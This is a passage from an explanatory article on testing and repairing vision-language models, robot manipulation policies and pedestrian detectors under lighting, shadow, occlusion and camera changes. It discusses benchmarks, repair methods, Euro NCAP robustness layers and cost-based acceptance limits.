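A wrong answer or movement is harder to diagnose than a wrong detection, where a tester can compare the detector's box with the labelled one and see at once what went wrong. Suppose a dim cupboard's door is closed, and a VLM wrongly says that a robot can put a mug inside. The model may have mistaken the closed door for an open one, which is an error of perception. Or it may have recognised that the door was closed but failed to conclude that the mug can't go in, which is an error of reasoning. If a robot then tries and drops the mug, the cause may also be the control of its arm and gripper.

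A robot also acts many times in a row, so it may recover from a bad image or fail the whole task because of it. If glare spoils one frame while the arm is half a metre from the mug, the robot can use the next frames to correct its path. But if the arm swerves and knocks the mug over, every later image shows a situation that the robot may never have met in training, however good the light. If a task has five stages and the robot completes each one 95% of the time, it finishes the whole task in $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of runs. If it can repair half of its failures as it goes, each stage succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole task about 88%.

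Single test images can't measure this, so robots need closed-loop tests, in which each action changes the next image. Two runs of the same task, one with a shadow and one without, are less closely matched than a pair of single images because they share only their starting point. Once the robot moves differently in one run, the images differ too, so the tester has to compare the outcomes of whole runs.

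### RoboStressBench's 16 kinds of difficulty

Wu and colleagues built RoboStressBench, a set of 7,183 examples, to find out which physical conditions cause problems for VLMs meant for robots. They took 2,927 examples from existing datasets because the pictures already contained a difficulty, such as glare or a transparent cup. Another 1,660 come from the internet or the researchers' own cameras, and the remaining 2,596 are edited versions of ordinary pictures. To add clutter around a stack of objects, for example, they drew a red rectangle around the stack and told an image generator to change only what lay outside it, then remove the rectangle. Six trained annotators labelled the difficulties, checked the edits and relabelled any picture in which the target had moved.

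The models had to locate a named object (3,411 examples), mark a place to put something (949), or answer multiple-choice questions about spatial relations (1,369), an object's state (633) or what to do next (821). These are the scores of the best of the 16 VLMs, a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, and of the two commercial models:

| Difficulty | Examples | Qwen3.5-35B | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 |
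|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark surface | 711 | 66.5% | 53.5% | 48.8% |
| Low contrast with background | 761 | 69.0% | 58.3% | 51.8% |
| Complex texture | 551 | 64.6% | 58.8% | 51.8% |
| Transparent object | 575 | 60.7% | 39.1% | 45.7% |
| Confusing reflections | 495 | 45.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Unusual viewpoint | 212 | 56.6% | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| Object cut off by image edge | 665 | 73.2% | 62.8% | 57.5% |
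| Small object | 496 | 56.7% | 47.4% | 48.5% |
| Whole image too bright | 364 | 61.8% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Part of image too bright | 575 | 71.0% | 65.9% | 54.1% |
| Whole image too dark | 521 | 55.3% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| Part of image too dark | 319 | 59.2% | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| Occlusion | 1,205 | 69.1% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Deformed object | 579 | 38.0% | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| Stacked objects | 865 | 27.1% | 21.8% | 27.3% |
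| Clutter | 1,658 | 45.8% | 33.1% | 31.1% |
| All examples | 7,183 | 58.1% | 46.2% | 44.8% |

(The counts add up to more than 7,183 because one picture can have several difficulties.)

Wu and colleagues conclude that geometry, which covers the four table rows from occlusion to clutter, does the most harm when a model has to locate something or judge spatial relations. In several models, difficult materials or viewpoints harmed planning more, and some models became noticeably worse at judging an object's state in difficult light. Within the geometry group, however, all three models in the table scored well above their own average on occluded objects. The low scores came from stacks, clutter and deformed objects.

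That doesn't show that occlusion is harmless, because most of the occluded pictures have no matching version without the occluder, and the benchmark doesn't grade how much is hidden. The mix of tasks may also differ between rows. If more of the stacked scenes ask for a box and more of the occluded ones ask a multiple-choice question, the gap between them partly reflects the strict scoring of boxes, which count as right only at an IoU of 0.95 or more.

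This strict grading also affects the overall ranking. GPT-5.5 was slightly better than Qwen3.5-35B on spatial questions (80.3% against 79.0%) and at marking places to put things (54.6% against 50.3%), yet it finished 12 points behind. When each task is weighted by its number of examples, about half of that gap comes from locating named objects and another third from planning. The planning scores also look odd, because Qwen3-VL-30B got 99.8% while its smaller 8B version got 64.2% and the newer Qwen3.6-27B got 68.8%. A near-perfect score on pictures chosen for their difficulty could mean the model had trained on similar questions or found clues in the wording. Running the models without the images would help settle this.

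Wu and colleagues also limited every output to 64 tokens, or about 50 English words. That is enough for a letter or four coordinates, but a model that reasons in writing first may reach the limit before it answers, particularly if hidden reasoning counts towards it. GPT-5.5 can't have reached the limit often on the spatial questions, but its scores of 38.9% on object states and 57.0% on planning might have been higher with more tokens for reasoning. Recent models needed to reason at more length to win the shell game. RoboStressBench therefore compares quick answers, and its figures for commercial models are weak evidence of what those models can do in a robot that can wait for an answer.

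### How many of the errors are perceptual

More reasoning may not help a model that has misread the picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text and symbols. Visual errors were likely to be common because 58% of the questions include an image. The team also chose the original questions because at least one of five models had failed them, so the 73% applies to this set of questions and not to everyday use.

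The benchmark also measures consistency, which matters if a robot asks a model for help several times during one task. If a model answers a question $n$ times and is right $c$ times, the chance that $k$ answers drawn from those $n$ are all right is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Kelly and colleagues had models attempt each question six times, then calculated the chance that four of those attempts, drawn at random, were all correct. A model that is right in five of the six attempts has an ordinary accuracy of 83% but only a 33% chance of getting all four right. They then required the same consistency across four similar versions of each question, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

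Models scored much lower on a second set of easy questions. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, answered 65.6% correctly in at least one of three attempts, and only 27.5% of the counting questions. The gap between 65.6% and 96% is due more to how the questions were selected than to the models, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer. Both benchmarks sort questions by skill, so neither gives a separate score for shadows, dim light or occlusion.

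*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) compares models answering on their own with the same models working as agents that take many steps. On 387 tasks, pooled across four pairings of a model with agent software, working as an agent reduced cases of misidentified people, objects or roles from 181 to 147. It barely reduced an error closely related to occlusion, in which a model takes two things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space. Those cases went from 102 to 101. Failed runs were longer than successful ones, so the agents weren't simply giving up early.

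### Moving the camera or changing the light

For robot arms, much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The robot policies usually receive images from one camera facing the table and another on the robot's wrist. Current policies complete almost all of the standard tasks, so it is hard to tell which policies are better. *LIBERO-Plus* turns the tasks into 10,030 variants by changing the camera, robot, light, background, image noise, object layout or instruction wording.

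Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six publicly released policies on all the variants, three times each. Four are vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into movements. The other two are world-action models, which also learn from video how a scene develops. The policies completed between 96.5% and 98.1% of the standard tasks. These are their success rates after each visual or physical change:

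| Change | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 95.4% | 93.7% | 98.5% |
| Background | 87.8% | 66.6% | 95.8% |
| Image noise | 82.5% | 67.2% | 90.2% |
| Object layout | 80.0% | 74.9% | 86.5% |
| Robot | 60.4% | 38.4% | 75.1% |
| Camera | 58.3% | 40.2% | 72.7% |

Changing the light lowered scores by about two points on average, and one policy, Cosmos Policy, did slightly better under changed light than on the standard tasks. Moving the camera lowered scores by about 39 points. Wang, Rao and colleagues attribute the difference to geometry, because a policy learns to connect positions in the image with movements of the arm. Changing the light leaves a mug at the same pixels, but turning a camera one metre away by 6 degrees moves the mug in the image about as far as pushing it 10 centimetres along the table would.

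Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest standard score of the six policies but averaged 73.9% over the six changes, below the 85.3% of $\pi_{0.5}$, which had the lowest standard score. This reversal is provisional because only three of the policies, including $\pi_{0.5}$ but not Xiaomi-Robotics-0, fully followed the official procedure. Even among those three, whose standard scores were within 1.4 points of one another, averages over the six changes ranged from 70.7% to 85.3%.

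### Changes before a task and during it

A lamp can go out before a robot starts or while it is carrying the mug. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* covers both cases, with 22 kinds of change made before the task and 20 made during it, on eight tasks that the developers kept out of their training data. They reviewed the changed tasks in six rounds to make sure that each one remained possible. These are the average success rates of five of its 17 policies:

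| Policy | Standard | Changed before | Changed during |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

The ranking changes in each column. MolmoAct2 does best with changes made before the task and LingBot-VA with changes during it, while $\pi_{0.5}$ overtakes two policies that beat it on the standard tasks. The averages in the last two columns aren't directly comparable because the lists of changes differ, but some changes appear in both. LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the camera was moved before the task and 60.8% when it moved during the task. When the place to put the object moved instead, LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs if the move came before the task and 29.2% if it came during the task. A brief camera shake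 may leave enough good frames to finish the task, whereas a basket that moves after the grasp makes the robot abandon a movement it has already begun.

A second camera helps a robot policy cope with occlusion. OpenVLA-OFT averaged 66.3% success when something hid the target throughout the task (covering 72% of the target in one illustrated case), against 95.8% when the occluder came and went. A version without the wrist camera fell to 1.7% under lasting occlusion and 68.3% under temporary occlusion. The two versions were trained differently, but their scores on the standard tasks are only eight points apart. Testers should therefore report which cameras the occluder hides the object from.

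Another experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* replaced the live images with the last one from before the disturbance, for about an eighth of the usual length of the task. After a camera movement, this old image raised the success of four of the five policies, including $\pi_{0.5}$ from 16.3% to 38.8%. The objects hadn't moved, so the old image still showed their positions correctly, while the new one caused the policy to misjudge them. Pausing the robot after a disturbance also raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four policies, though it lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by 16. Some failures under changed conditions therefore happen because the policy doesn't wait for better evidence, which accuracy on single images can't show.

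### Hiding the object or the gripper

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) interferes with the images while the robot works. It ran six policies in about 196,000 simulated episodes across 96 settings. In one group of settings, a mask hid between 25% and 100% of the object the robot had to pick up, on four schedules. The policies still succeeded in 81% to 93% of runs. Success fell to between 16% and 72% when the mask covered the gripper, the point where the gripper met the object, or the point where the object met its destination. Hiding the gripper did the most harm to every policy.

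The benchmark's developers warn that a policy that succeeds when the object is hidden may have memorised where objects usually stand. Its success therefore doesn't show that a robot can compare the positions of its gripper and the object without a clear view of the object. The developers have good evidence for their warning. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 92.8% of the time when they added an object of the target's colour, but only 4.3% of the time when they put another object in the target's usual place. No policy did better than about 22% in the second test, and the robots often grasped whatever stood in the usual place. An occlusion test in which objects always start in the same places can therefore reward a policy for ignoring the image.

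Briefly losing the whole picture did far less harm than losing one camera's view for a long time. With blackouts or noise at certain moments, the policies succeeded in 68% to 86% of runs. These disruptions had relatively little effect during the grasp itself, but often did more harm while the robot was approaching or carrying the object. Success averaged between 10% and 29% when only one of the two cameras worked, or when a constant or duplicated image replaced the other camera's view.

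The developers then carried out 200 runs on a real Franka robot arm, with two policies, two tasks and ten runs per condition. These are the numbers of successes out of ten for two of the conditions:

| Task and policy | Normal | Target hidden from outside camera | Outside camera black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Pick and place, LaWAM | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Move, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 10 | 0 | 1 |
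| Move, LaWAM | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of these robots failed when the target was hidden from one camera, even though it was still visible to the wrist camera. That is much worse than the 81% to 93% success rates under simulated masks. This may be partly because a mask over an object can still show where it is, while an object that vanishes from one view leaves only an empty table there. In simulation, success also fell to between 47% and 69% when an object appeared in only one of the two views. Ten runs is a small sample, and a robot that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten in about 6% of such tests. Four results this low are still strong evidence that tolerance of simulated masks doesn't carry over to every kind of real occlusion.

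### Why changed light does so little harm

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, tested dimmer light on longer household tasks: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls and washing lettuce. They had screened 16 tasks and kept the four that the policy, GR00T N1.5, completed in at least 12 of 20 ordinary runs. (Two other policies succeeded only once or twice in 40 runs, so they dropped out.) Each changed run shared its starting state and random seed with an ordinary one. The policy's normal success rate was 73.8%. These are the losses in percentage points at three severity levels, followed by the number of the 80 pairs in which the outcome changed:

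| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 of normal | 1.2; 13 | −2.5; 12 | 2.5; 18 |
| Camera turned by up to 2°, 6° and 10° | 0.0; 8 | 18.8; 27 | 13.8; 25 |
| Robot base displaced | 7.5; 22 | 15.0; 26 | 26.3; 27 |
| Blurred images | 18.8; 29 | 51.3; 47 | 73.8; 59 |

Dimmer light changed the outcome of 12 to 18 runs out of 80, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled, and the average loss can't be distinguished from zero. The random seed was the same, so the dimming must have altered the robot's movements. It may not have made the task harder, though, because in a long task a tiny difference in one movement can grow until it determines whether a bowl slips. A control with an equally small but irrelevant change, such as one level of brightness in a corner of the image, would show how many outcomes change even when the task is no harder.

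Wang, Liu and colleagues also recorded the first stage that each failed run didn't complete. Turning the camera by up to 6 degrees and applying the mildest blur each lowered the success rate by 18.8 points. Of the runs that succeeded without the change but failed with it, 19% failed before the first milestone with the turned camera, and 36% with the mildest blur. At the strongest blur, all such runs failed before the first milestone. This record distinguishes a robot that can't begin a task from one that begins well and fails later, but it doesn't show whether perception or control failed first.

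One explanation for the small effect of light is that these policies have learned to ignore it. Two things support this: several benchmarks found a small effect, and the light settings in *LIBERO-Plus* change more than brightness. Among the five policies with published averages in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, scores fell by 0 to 2.9 points when the lighting, shadow or exposure changed during the task.

By comparison, the simulated changes can be mild. Reducing light to 0.4 of normal is a loss of 1.3 stops, less than even the mildest level in *DarkQA*. Dimming a simulator's lamps also doesn't by itself add the noise that a real camera produces in poor light. On *LIBERO-Plus*, image noise lowered the six policies' scores by 15 points on average, while changes in light lowered them by two. The results therefore support a claim about ordinary variations in a lit room, but provide little evidence about performance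 in a kitchen at night.

A third possible explanation is that the policy has memorized where the target usually is. A policy that reaches for the usual place doesn't need to see the target well, so it can pass both lighting and masking tests. A factorial test could distinguish between the explanations by dimming the lamps by 0, 2, 4 and 6 stops with realistic noise, and moving the target away from its usual place in half of the runs at each light level. A policy that relies on memory would miss the moved targets even in full light, while one that relies on the image would find them in full light but fail as the noise grows.

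None of the 200 runs on the Franka arm varied the light. In the LanEvil++ study, small road robots did badly around imitation road damage and real shadows that resembled the lines they had to follow. A tester of robot arms should therefore try shadows that resemble something relevant to the task, such as a mug-shaped shadow beside the real mug, before concluding from tests with dimmed lamps that light doesn't matter.

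## Repairing the model, retesting it and deciding on its use

The easiest repair may not require changing the model. In the invented tally of the pedestrian detector's errors, lowering the confidence threshold recovered most of the pedestrians missed in dim light, but it wouldn't correct the badly placed boxes under the tree shadow.

These are reasonable first repairs for five causes, each with a retest that could show that it hasn't worked:

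| Diagnosed cause | Repair to try first | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Good boxes with low confidence | Lower threshold in dim light | New dim scenes, including some without people |
| Boxes stretched along shadows | Training images with tight boxes | Shadows of another shape on new streets |
| Occluder mistaken for the object | Training with many kinds of occluder | A kind of occluder absent from training |
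| Reliance on the object's usual place | Training with objects in varied places | Places absent from training |
| Detail lost in the camera | More light, another exposure or another sensor | Real scenes in the dark |

### Keeping the retest separate from the repair

If the tester retrains the detector on the shadow scenes that revealed the problem, a retest on those scenes partly measures how well it has memorised them. Before the repair begins, the tester should therefore divide the scenes into a set for training, a set for comparing possible repairs, and a final set that stays unused until the repair is finished. All scenes from the same street should go into the same set, because neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical.

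The final set needs new forms of the nuisance factor as well as new scenes. Suppose the tester retrains the detector with tree shadows and gets these (invented) results:

| Retest | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tree shadows, streets used in training | 80.5% | 91.0% |
| Tree shadows, new streets | 80.5% | 87.0% |
| Fence shadows, new streets | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Plain sun, new streets | 92.0% | 91.2% |

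The repair improves detection under tree shadows by 10.5 points on familiar streets and 6.5 on new ones, but under fence shadows by only 1.5, so the detector has learned more about the shadows of trees than about shadows in general. It also does 0.8 points worse in plain sun. If one scene in ten on new streets has a tree shadow and the rest are in plain sun, the gain under tree shadows adds 0.65 points to overall accuracy and the loss in plain sun removes 0.72, so the repaired detector would find slightly fewer pedestrians than the original.

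### Tuning against the same shifted set

A team that tries many repairs and keeps the one with the best score on the shifted set is fitting the model to that set, even if it never trains on the images. Part of the winning score is luck. If 200 versions of a model are equally accurate and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will typically be about 2.7 points above their true accuracy. Another part is real improvement, but it may be limited to the trees, camera and sun angles in the set. After enough rounds, the shifted set is effectively an ordinary test set, and a high score on it is little evidence of how the model will handle shadows that the team hasn't tuned for.

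Such overfitting is a greater concern with shifted sets than with ImageNet, where Recht and colleagues found little sign of it after researchers had reused the test images for nearly a decade. Shifted sets are usually much smaller, so luck affects the results more. They also have to represent conditions that nobody has photographed yet, so a narrow improvement is less useful.

Car safety ratings have had a similar problem. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates new cars, used to test automatic braking at a few fixed points. Palao, Schram and colleagues report in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that carmakers can optimise a system for such points without making it equally reliable elsewhere. In trials with four vehicles, some systems that scored well on the standard tests braked much less effectively after the testers added traffic cones or a parked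 car. Euro NCAP has since expanded one test, in which the car ahead brakes, from four cases to a grid with 11 speed combinations and seven points of impact, and it picks the cases to verify at random. A tester with a renderer can similarly generate new scenes for each final test.

### Training with more varied light

The obvious repair for a model that fails in unfamiliar light is to train it on more kinds of light. In *Generalization Gap in Data Augmentation*, Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared real variety with artificial variety. They photographed ten toy dogs under 15 lamp settings (three colours at five strengths). They trained six classifiers on 15,000 of these pictures, and the same six on a similar number taken under a single setting. For the test pictures, they varied the strength of the lamps continuously.

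They also tried two ways of imitating the missing light. For one, they photographed a grey card under all 15 settings and used the measured colour ratios to recolour the single-light pictures. The other, colour jitter, randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. These are the accuracies on the test pictures:

| Training pictures | Lowest of six | Highest of six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
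| 15 real settings | 98.1% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| One setting | 26.4% | 38.2% | 33.0% |
| One setting, recoloured with grey-card ratios | 82.5% | 94.4% | 88.6% |
| One setting, with tuned colour jitter | 82.1% | 95.1% | 89.3% |

Each imitation recovered about 85% of the lost accuracy. Xiao and colleagues conclude that augmentation can't fully replace real variety, which is plausible, since multiplying pixel values can't restore a clipped highlight. But the classifiers trained on real variety had already seen the test lamps, so the remaining gap of about ten points doesn't show which method would do better under a lamp new to all the classifiers. The two lamps were placed to prevent shadows, so the experiment provides no evidence about shadows.

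The 89.3% result for jitter is also not an independent estimate, because Xiao and colleagues tuned the jitter over 200 rounds for each classifier and scored every round on the test pictures. Even with that advantage, jitter did worse than the grey-card method for three of the six classifiers. Measuring the light where a model will operate may therefore be a better use of time than a long search for augmentation settings.

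The classifiers were scaled-down versions of standard networks, so large models trained on web photographs may not show the same drop to 33%. Augmentation also has to match the cause of the errors. In OOD-CV, AugMix helped with unusual texture and weather but not with unusual shape or pose.

### Training on the regions a model misreads

Changing the colours of training images won't stop a lane detector from mistaking a fence's shadow for a painted line. Zhang and colleagues, who built the LanEvil++ benchmark of misleading road patterns, instead take images on which the detector scores below average and make a heat map of each. They cut out rectangles where the map doesn't match the true lane lines and blend them into other training images. They place strongly highlighted pieces where the detector's response is weak, and weakly highlighted pieces where it is strong. The correct lane positions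 stay the same, so training penalises the detector for reporting a line on the added piece.

The method raised the accuracy of two detectors, LaneATT and UFLD, by an average of 4.23 points on the misleading patterns. Five common alternatives, including blending whole images and hiding random patches, raised it by an average of 1.24 points. The patterns had originally lowered the two detectors' accuracy by an average of 4.9 points, so the method's gain was nearly as large as the loss. Better accuracy on all images would produce the same gain, so this doesn't mean the detectors are almost immune to the patterns.

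Heat maps are weak evidence of what caused an error, but that matters less here because the retest measures whether training on the marked regions helps. Zhang and colleagues also retested on snow, blur, noise and other image damage. On several of these, LaneATT scored one or two points higher with their method than with the alternatives, which suggests that the repair isn't limited to the 14 patterns. To check whether it works for shadows in general, a tester could take the pieces only from scenes with streetlight, fence and rail shadows, then retest on wire shadows.

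### Correcting the image before answering

StressDART, a method that Wu and colleagues tested on RoboStressBench, changes a model's input without retraining the model. A vision-language model first identifies the main difficulty in the picture, such as darkness or a very small object. An image editor then applies a matching correction, such as brightening the picture or enlarging part of it, and the model answers the question using both the original and the edited picture.

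Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy rose from 43.2% to 48.9% when it answered from the corrected picture alone, and to 49.0% when it also had the original. The last two figures differ by about seven questions out of 7,183, too few to show that keeping the original helps. The overall gain is clear but modest. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B scored 49.7% on the uncorrected pictures, so switching to it would help as much without running an image editor for each question.

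The editor can also change the content of a picture. If it brightens a dim cupboard and draws a plausible handle where the original had only noise, the model may answer confidently about a handle that doesn't exist. All the pictures in the benchmark contain some difficulty, so the scores don't show how often the method would spoil an ordinary picture. An image editor added the difficulty to over a third of them, and such changes may be easier for another editor to undo than real glare or darkness. A retest should therefore include ordinary pictures and photographs taken in difficult light.

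### Training a robot policy to ignore appearance

A robot policy can learn to use how a scene looks as a cue for what to do. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed this by training a policy on one group of tasks filmed from the left and another filmed from the right. When they swapped the views, the policy never completed the task it was told to do. In 73% of runs, it instead did a task from the group it had seen from that side in training.

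Their method, DILL, first trains two encoders, which are networks that turn a short video into a list of numbers. One should describe what is happening and the other how the scene looks. For the first encoder, a matching pair consists of the same clip with two different appearances, for instance with a different background. For the second, it consists of two different clips altered in the same way. Both encoders learn by minimising

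$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k^+)/\tau)},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i^+$ are the encoder's outputs for the two clips of pair $i$, $B$ is the number of pairs, sim measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when each clip is much more similar to its own partner than to the partners of other clips. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's description of the next few frames and to choose its movements partly from that prediction. A further penalty discourages it from using the information about appearance.

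With the views swapped, DILL completed 58% of the tasks and did the wrong task in 5% of runs. Kim and colleagues also tested it on four kinds of visual change from LIBERO-Plus, giving every policy only the camera that faces the table. The middle row of the table is a control, trained on the same altered images as DILL but without its method:

| Policy | Standard | Camera | Light | Background | Noise | Average of the four |
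|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% | 57.7% |
| Control | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% | 38.2% |
| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% | 69.1% |

The control had nearly the same standard score as DILL but did far worse after the changes, so the altered images alone don't explain the improvement. DILL's average is 11.4 points above that of OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest outside policy in the comparison, but without the camera tests, OpenVLA-OFT averages 73.4% and DILL 69.4%. For a robot with a fixed camera in a room where the light changes, OpenVLA-OFT would be the better choice. Six other current policies, tested by Wang, Rao and colleagues, averaged 81% over the same four kinds of change, though policies in such tests usually have a wrist camera as well.

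The strongest evidence for DILL is a retest on a real robot with cast shadows, moving backgrounds and foreground clutter, all of which were absent from the encoders' training. These changes lowered an ordinary policy's success rate from 84.1% to 64.0%, while DILL's fell only from 88.9% to 82.0%. The figures combine all three changes, so they don't show how much DILL helps with shadows alone. Kim and colleagues warn that making a policy ignore appearance too strictly can remove information it needs, because a background that is irrelevant to one task may matter in another.

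### Adding a sensor and checking the whole car

When the camera fails to detect an object, a different sensor may be the right repair. In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues mounted one camera and one long-range radar on a car and drove it towards car-shaped targets on a proving ground. Darkness harmed the camera's performance more than any other change they tried. The camera detected the targets less often and misjudged their distance and speed more. The radar was largely unaffected because it sends out its own radio waves and doesn't rely on visible light.

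Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can mostly meet Euro NCAP's new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying more accurate sensors. That may be true of a car that can rely on its radar in the dark, but adjusting the software can't recover an object that neither sensor detected. The study used only one model of each sensor and no pedestrian targets. Radar also can't detect painted lane lines, so it wouldn't stop a lane detector from following the shadow of a fence.

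The requirements are called robustness layers. Each adds a complication to a standard crash-avoidance test. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes darkness (1 lux), glare from low sun or headlamps, clutter, bad weather and altered obstructions, as well as small changes in how the target moves. None of the layers is a cast shadow. A car can score for them in a given scenario only if it has at least half of the available standard points, and the score is then

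$$\text{robustness score} = \frac{\text{available robustness points}}{\text{number of applicable layers}} \times \text{number of layers claimed}.$$

Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's own data from real roads for the visual layers. It may ask for a track test of darkness, headlamp glare, clutter or obstructions, but not of sun glare. In the dark, the car passes if its result is in any band except the worst. Palao and colleagues confirm that Euro NCAP accepts some loss of performance as long as the system keeps working.

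The layers also count for little in the score. Robustness makes up about 10% of the score for frontal collisions, and eight layers apply when a car approaches a stationary one from behind, so darkness is worth about 1.25% of the points in that scenario. A car can earn a good overall rating and still brake poorly at night, so a buyer who often drives in the dark needs the separate result for darkness.

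### Setting an acceptance limit

How large an accuracy drop is acceptable depends on what the errors cost and how often the condition occurs. If $p_c$ is the share of scenes with condition $c$, $m_c$ and $f_c$ are the misses and false alarms per 1,000 such scenes, and $C_M$ and $C_F$ are their costs, the expected cost per 1,000 scenes is

$$K = \sum_c p_c\,(C_M m_c + C_F f_c).$$

Suppose a depot wants to use the pedestrian detector on a slow delivery vehicle with a human supervisor on board. A false alarm causes a needless stop, which costs 1 unit. A miss costs 50, because the supervisor has to brake. The present system costs 4,500 units per 1,000 scenes, and the depot won't accept a worse one. These are the detector's invented error counts from before the repair, with the lower threshold in dim light:

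| Condition | Share of scenes | Misses per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Contribution to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sun | 80% | 80 | 40 | 3,232 |
| Tree shadow | 10% | 195 | 130 | 988 |
| Low light | 6% | 90 | 42 | 273 |
| Van hides the legs | 4% | 195 | 45 | 392 |

The total is about 4,880 units, above the permitted 4,500, so the detector fails. The other three conditions account for about 3,896 units, leaving 604 for tree shadows. Tree shadows make up a tenth of the scenes, so the limit is 6,040 units per 1,000 shadow scenes. With 130 false alarms, the detector can miss at most 118, which means its accuracy must be at least 88.2%, no more than 3.8 points below its accuracy in plain sun. If tree shadows made up 30% of the scenes and plain sun 60%, the detector would need about 91% accuracy in shadow.

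The number of pedestrians the detector misses will vary by chance from test to test, so the test result needs to be below the limit by some margin. In a test of 1,000 shadow scenes, the detector should miss no more than 99 pedestrians, so that the upper end of the 95% interval stays within the limit.

The retrained detector reached 87.0% under tree shadows on new streets but fell to 91.2% in plain sun. If nothing else changed, its total cost would be about 4,879 units, almost the same as before the repair. A simpler solution is to keep the vehicle off tree-lined roads when the sun is low. If plain-sun scenes replace the shadow scenes, the original detector has a total cost of about 4,300 units and passes.

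If the detector missed everyone in a condition found in one scene per 1,000, that would add only 50 units to the total. For a vehicle that could injure someone, the depot should also set a maximum miss rate for each condition. The calculation should also include false alarms on empty roads, because every test scene contains a pedestrian and most of a real journey may not. Euro NCAP similarly requires a manufacturer to document that false alarms are rare in real driving if its car, travelling at 40 km/h or more in a test, brakes hard enough to cut its speed by over 35 km/h.

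A pass applies to the tested model and camera, in roughly the mix of conditions assumed in the calculation. It doesn't cover a software update, a new route or a combination such as a van and a shadow. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out failures. Once the vehicle is in use, the depot can check the result by recording each time the supervisor has to brake for a pedestrian the model missed. With the restriction on tree-lined roads, the depot can expect about 85 such cases per 1,000 scenes, based on the test. A clearly higher count would be a reason to withdraw the vehicle and test again.
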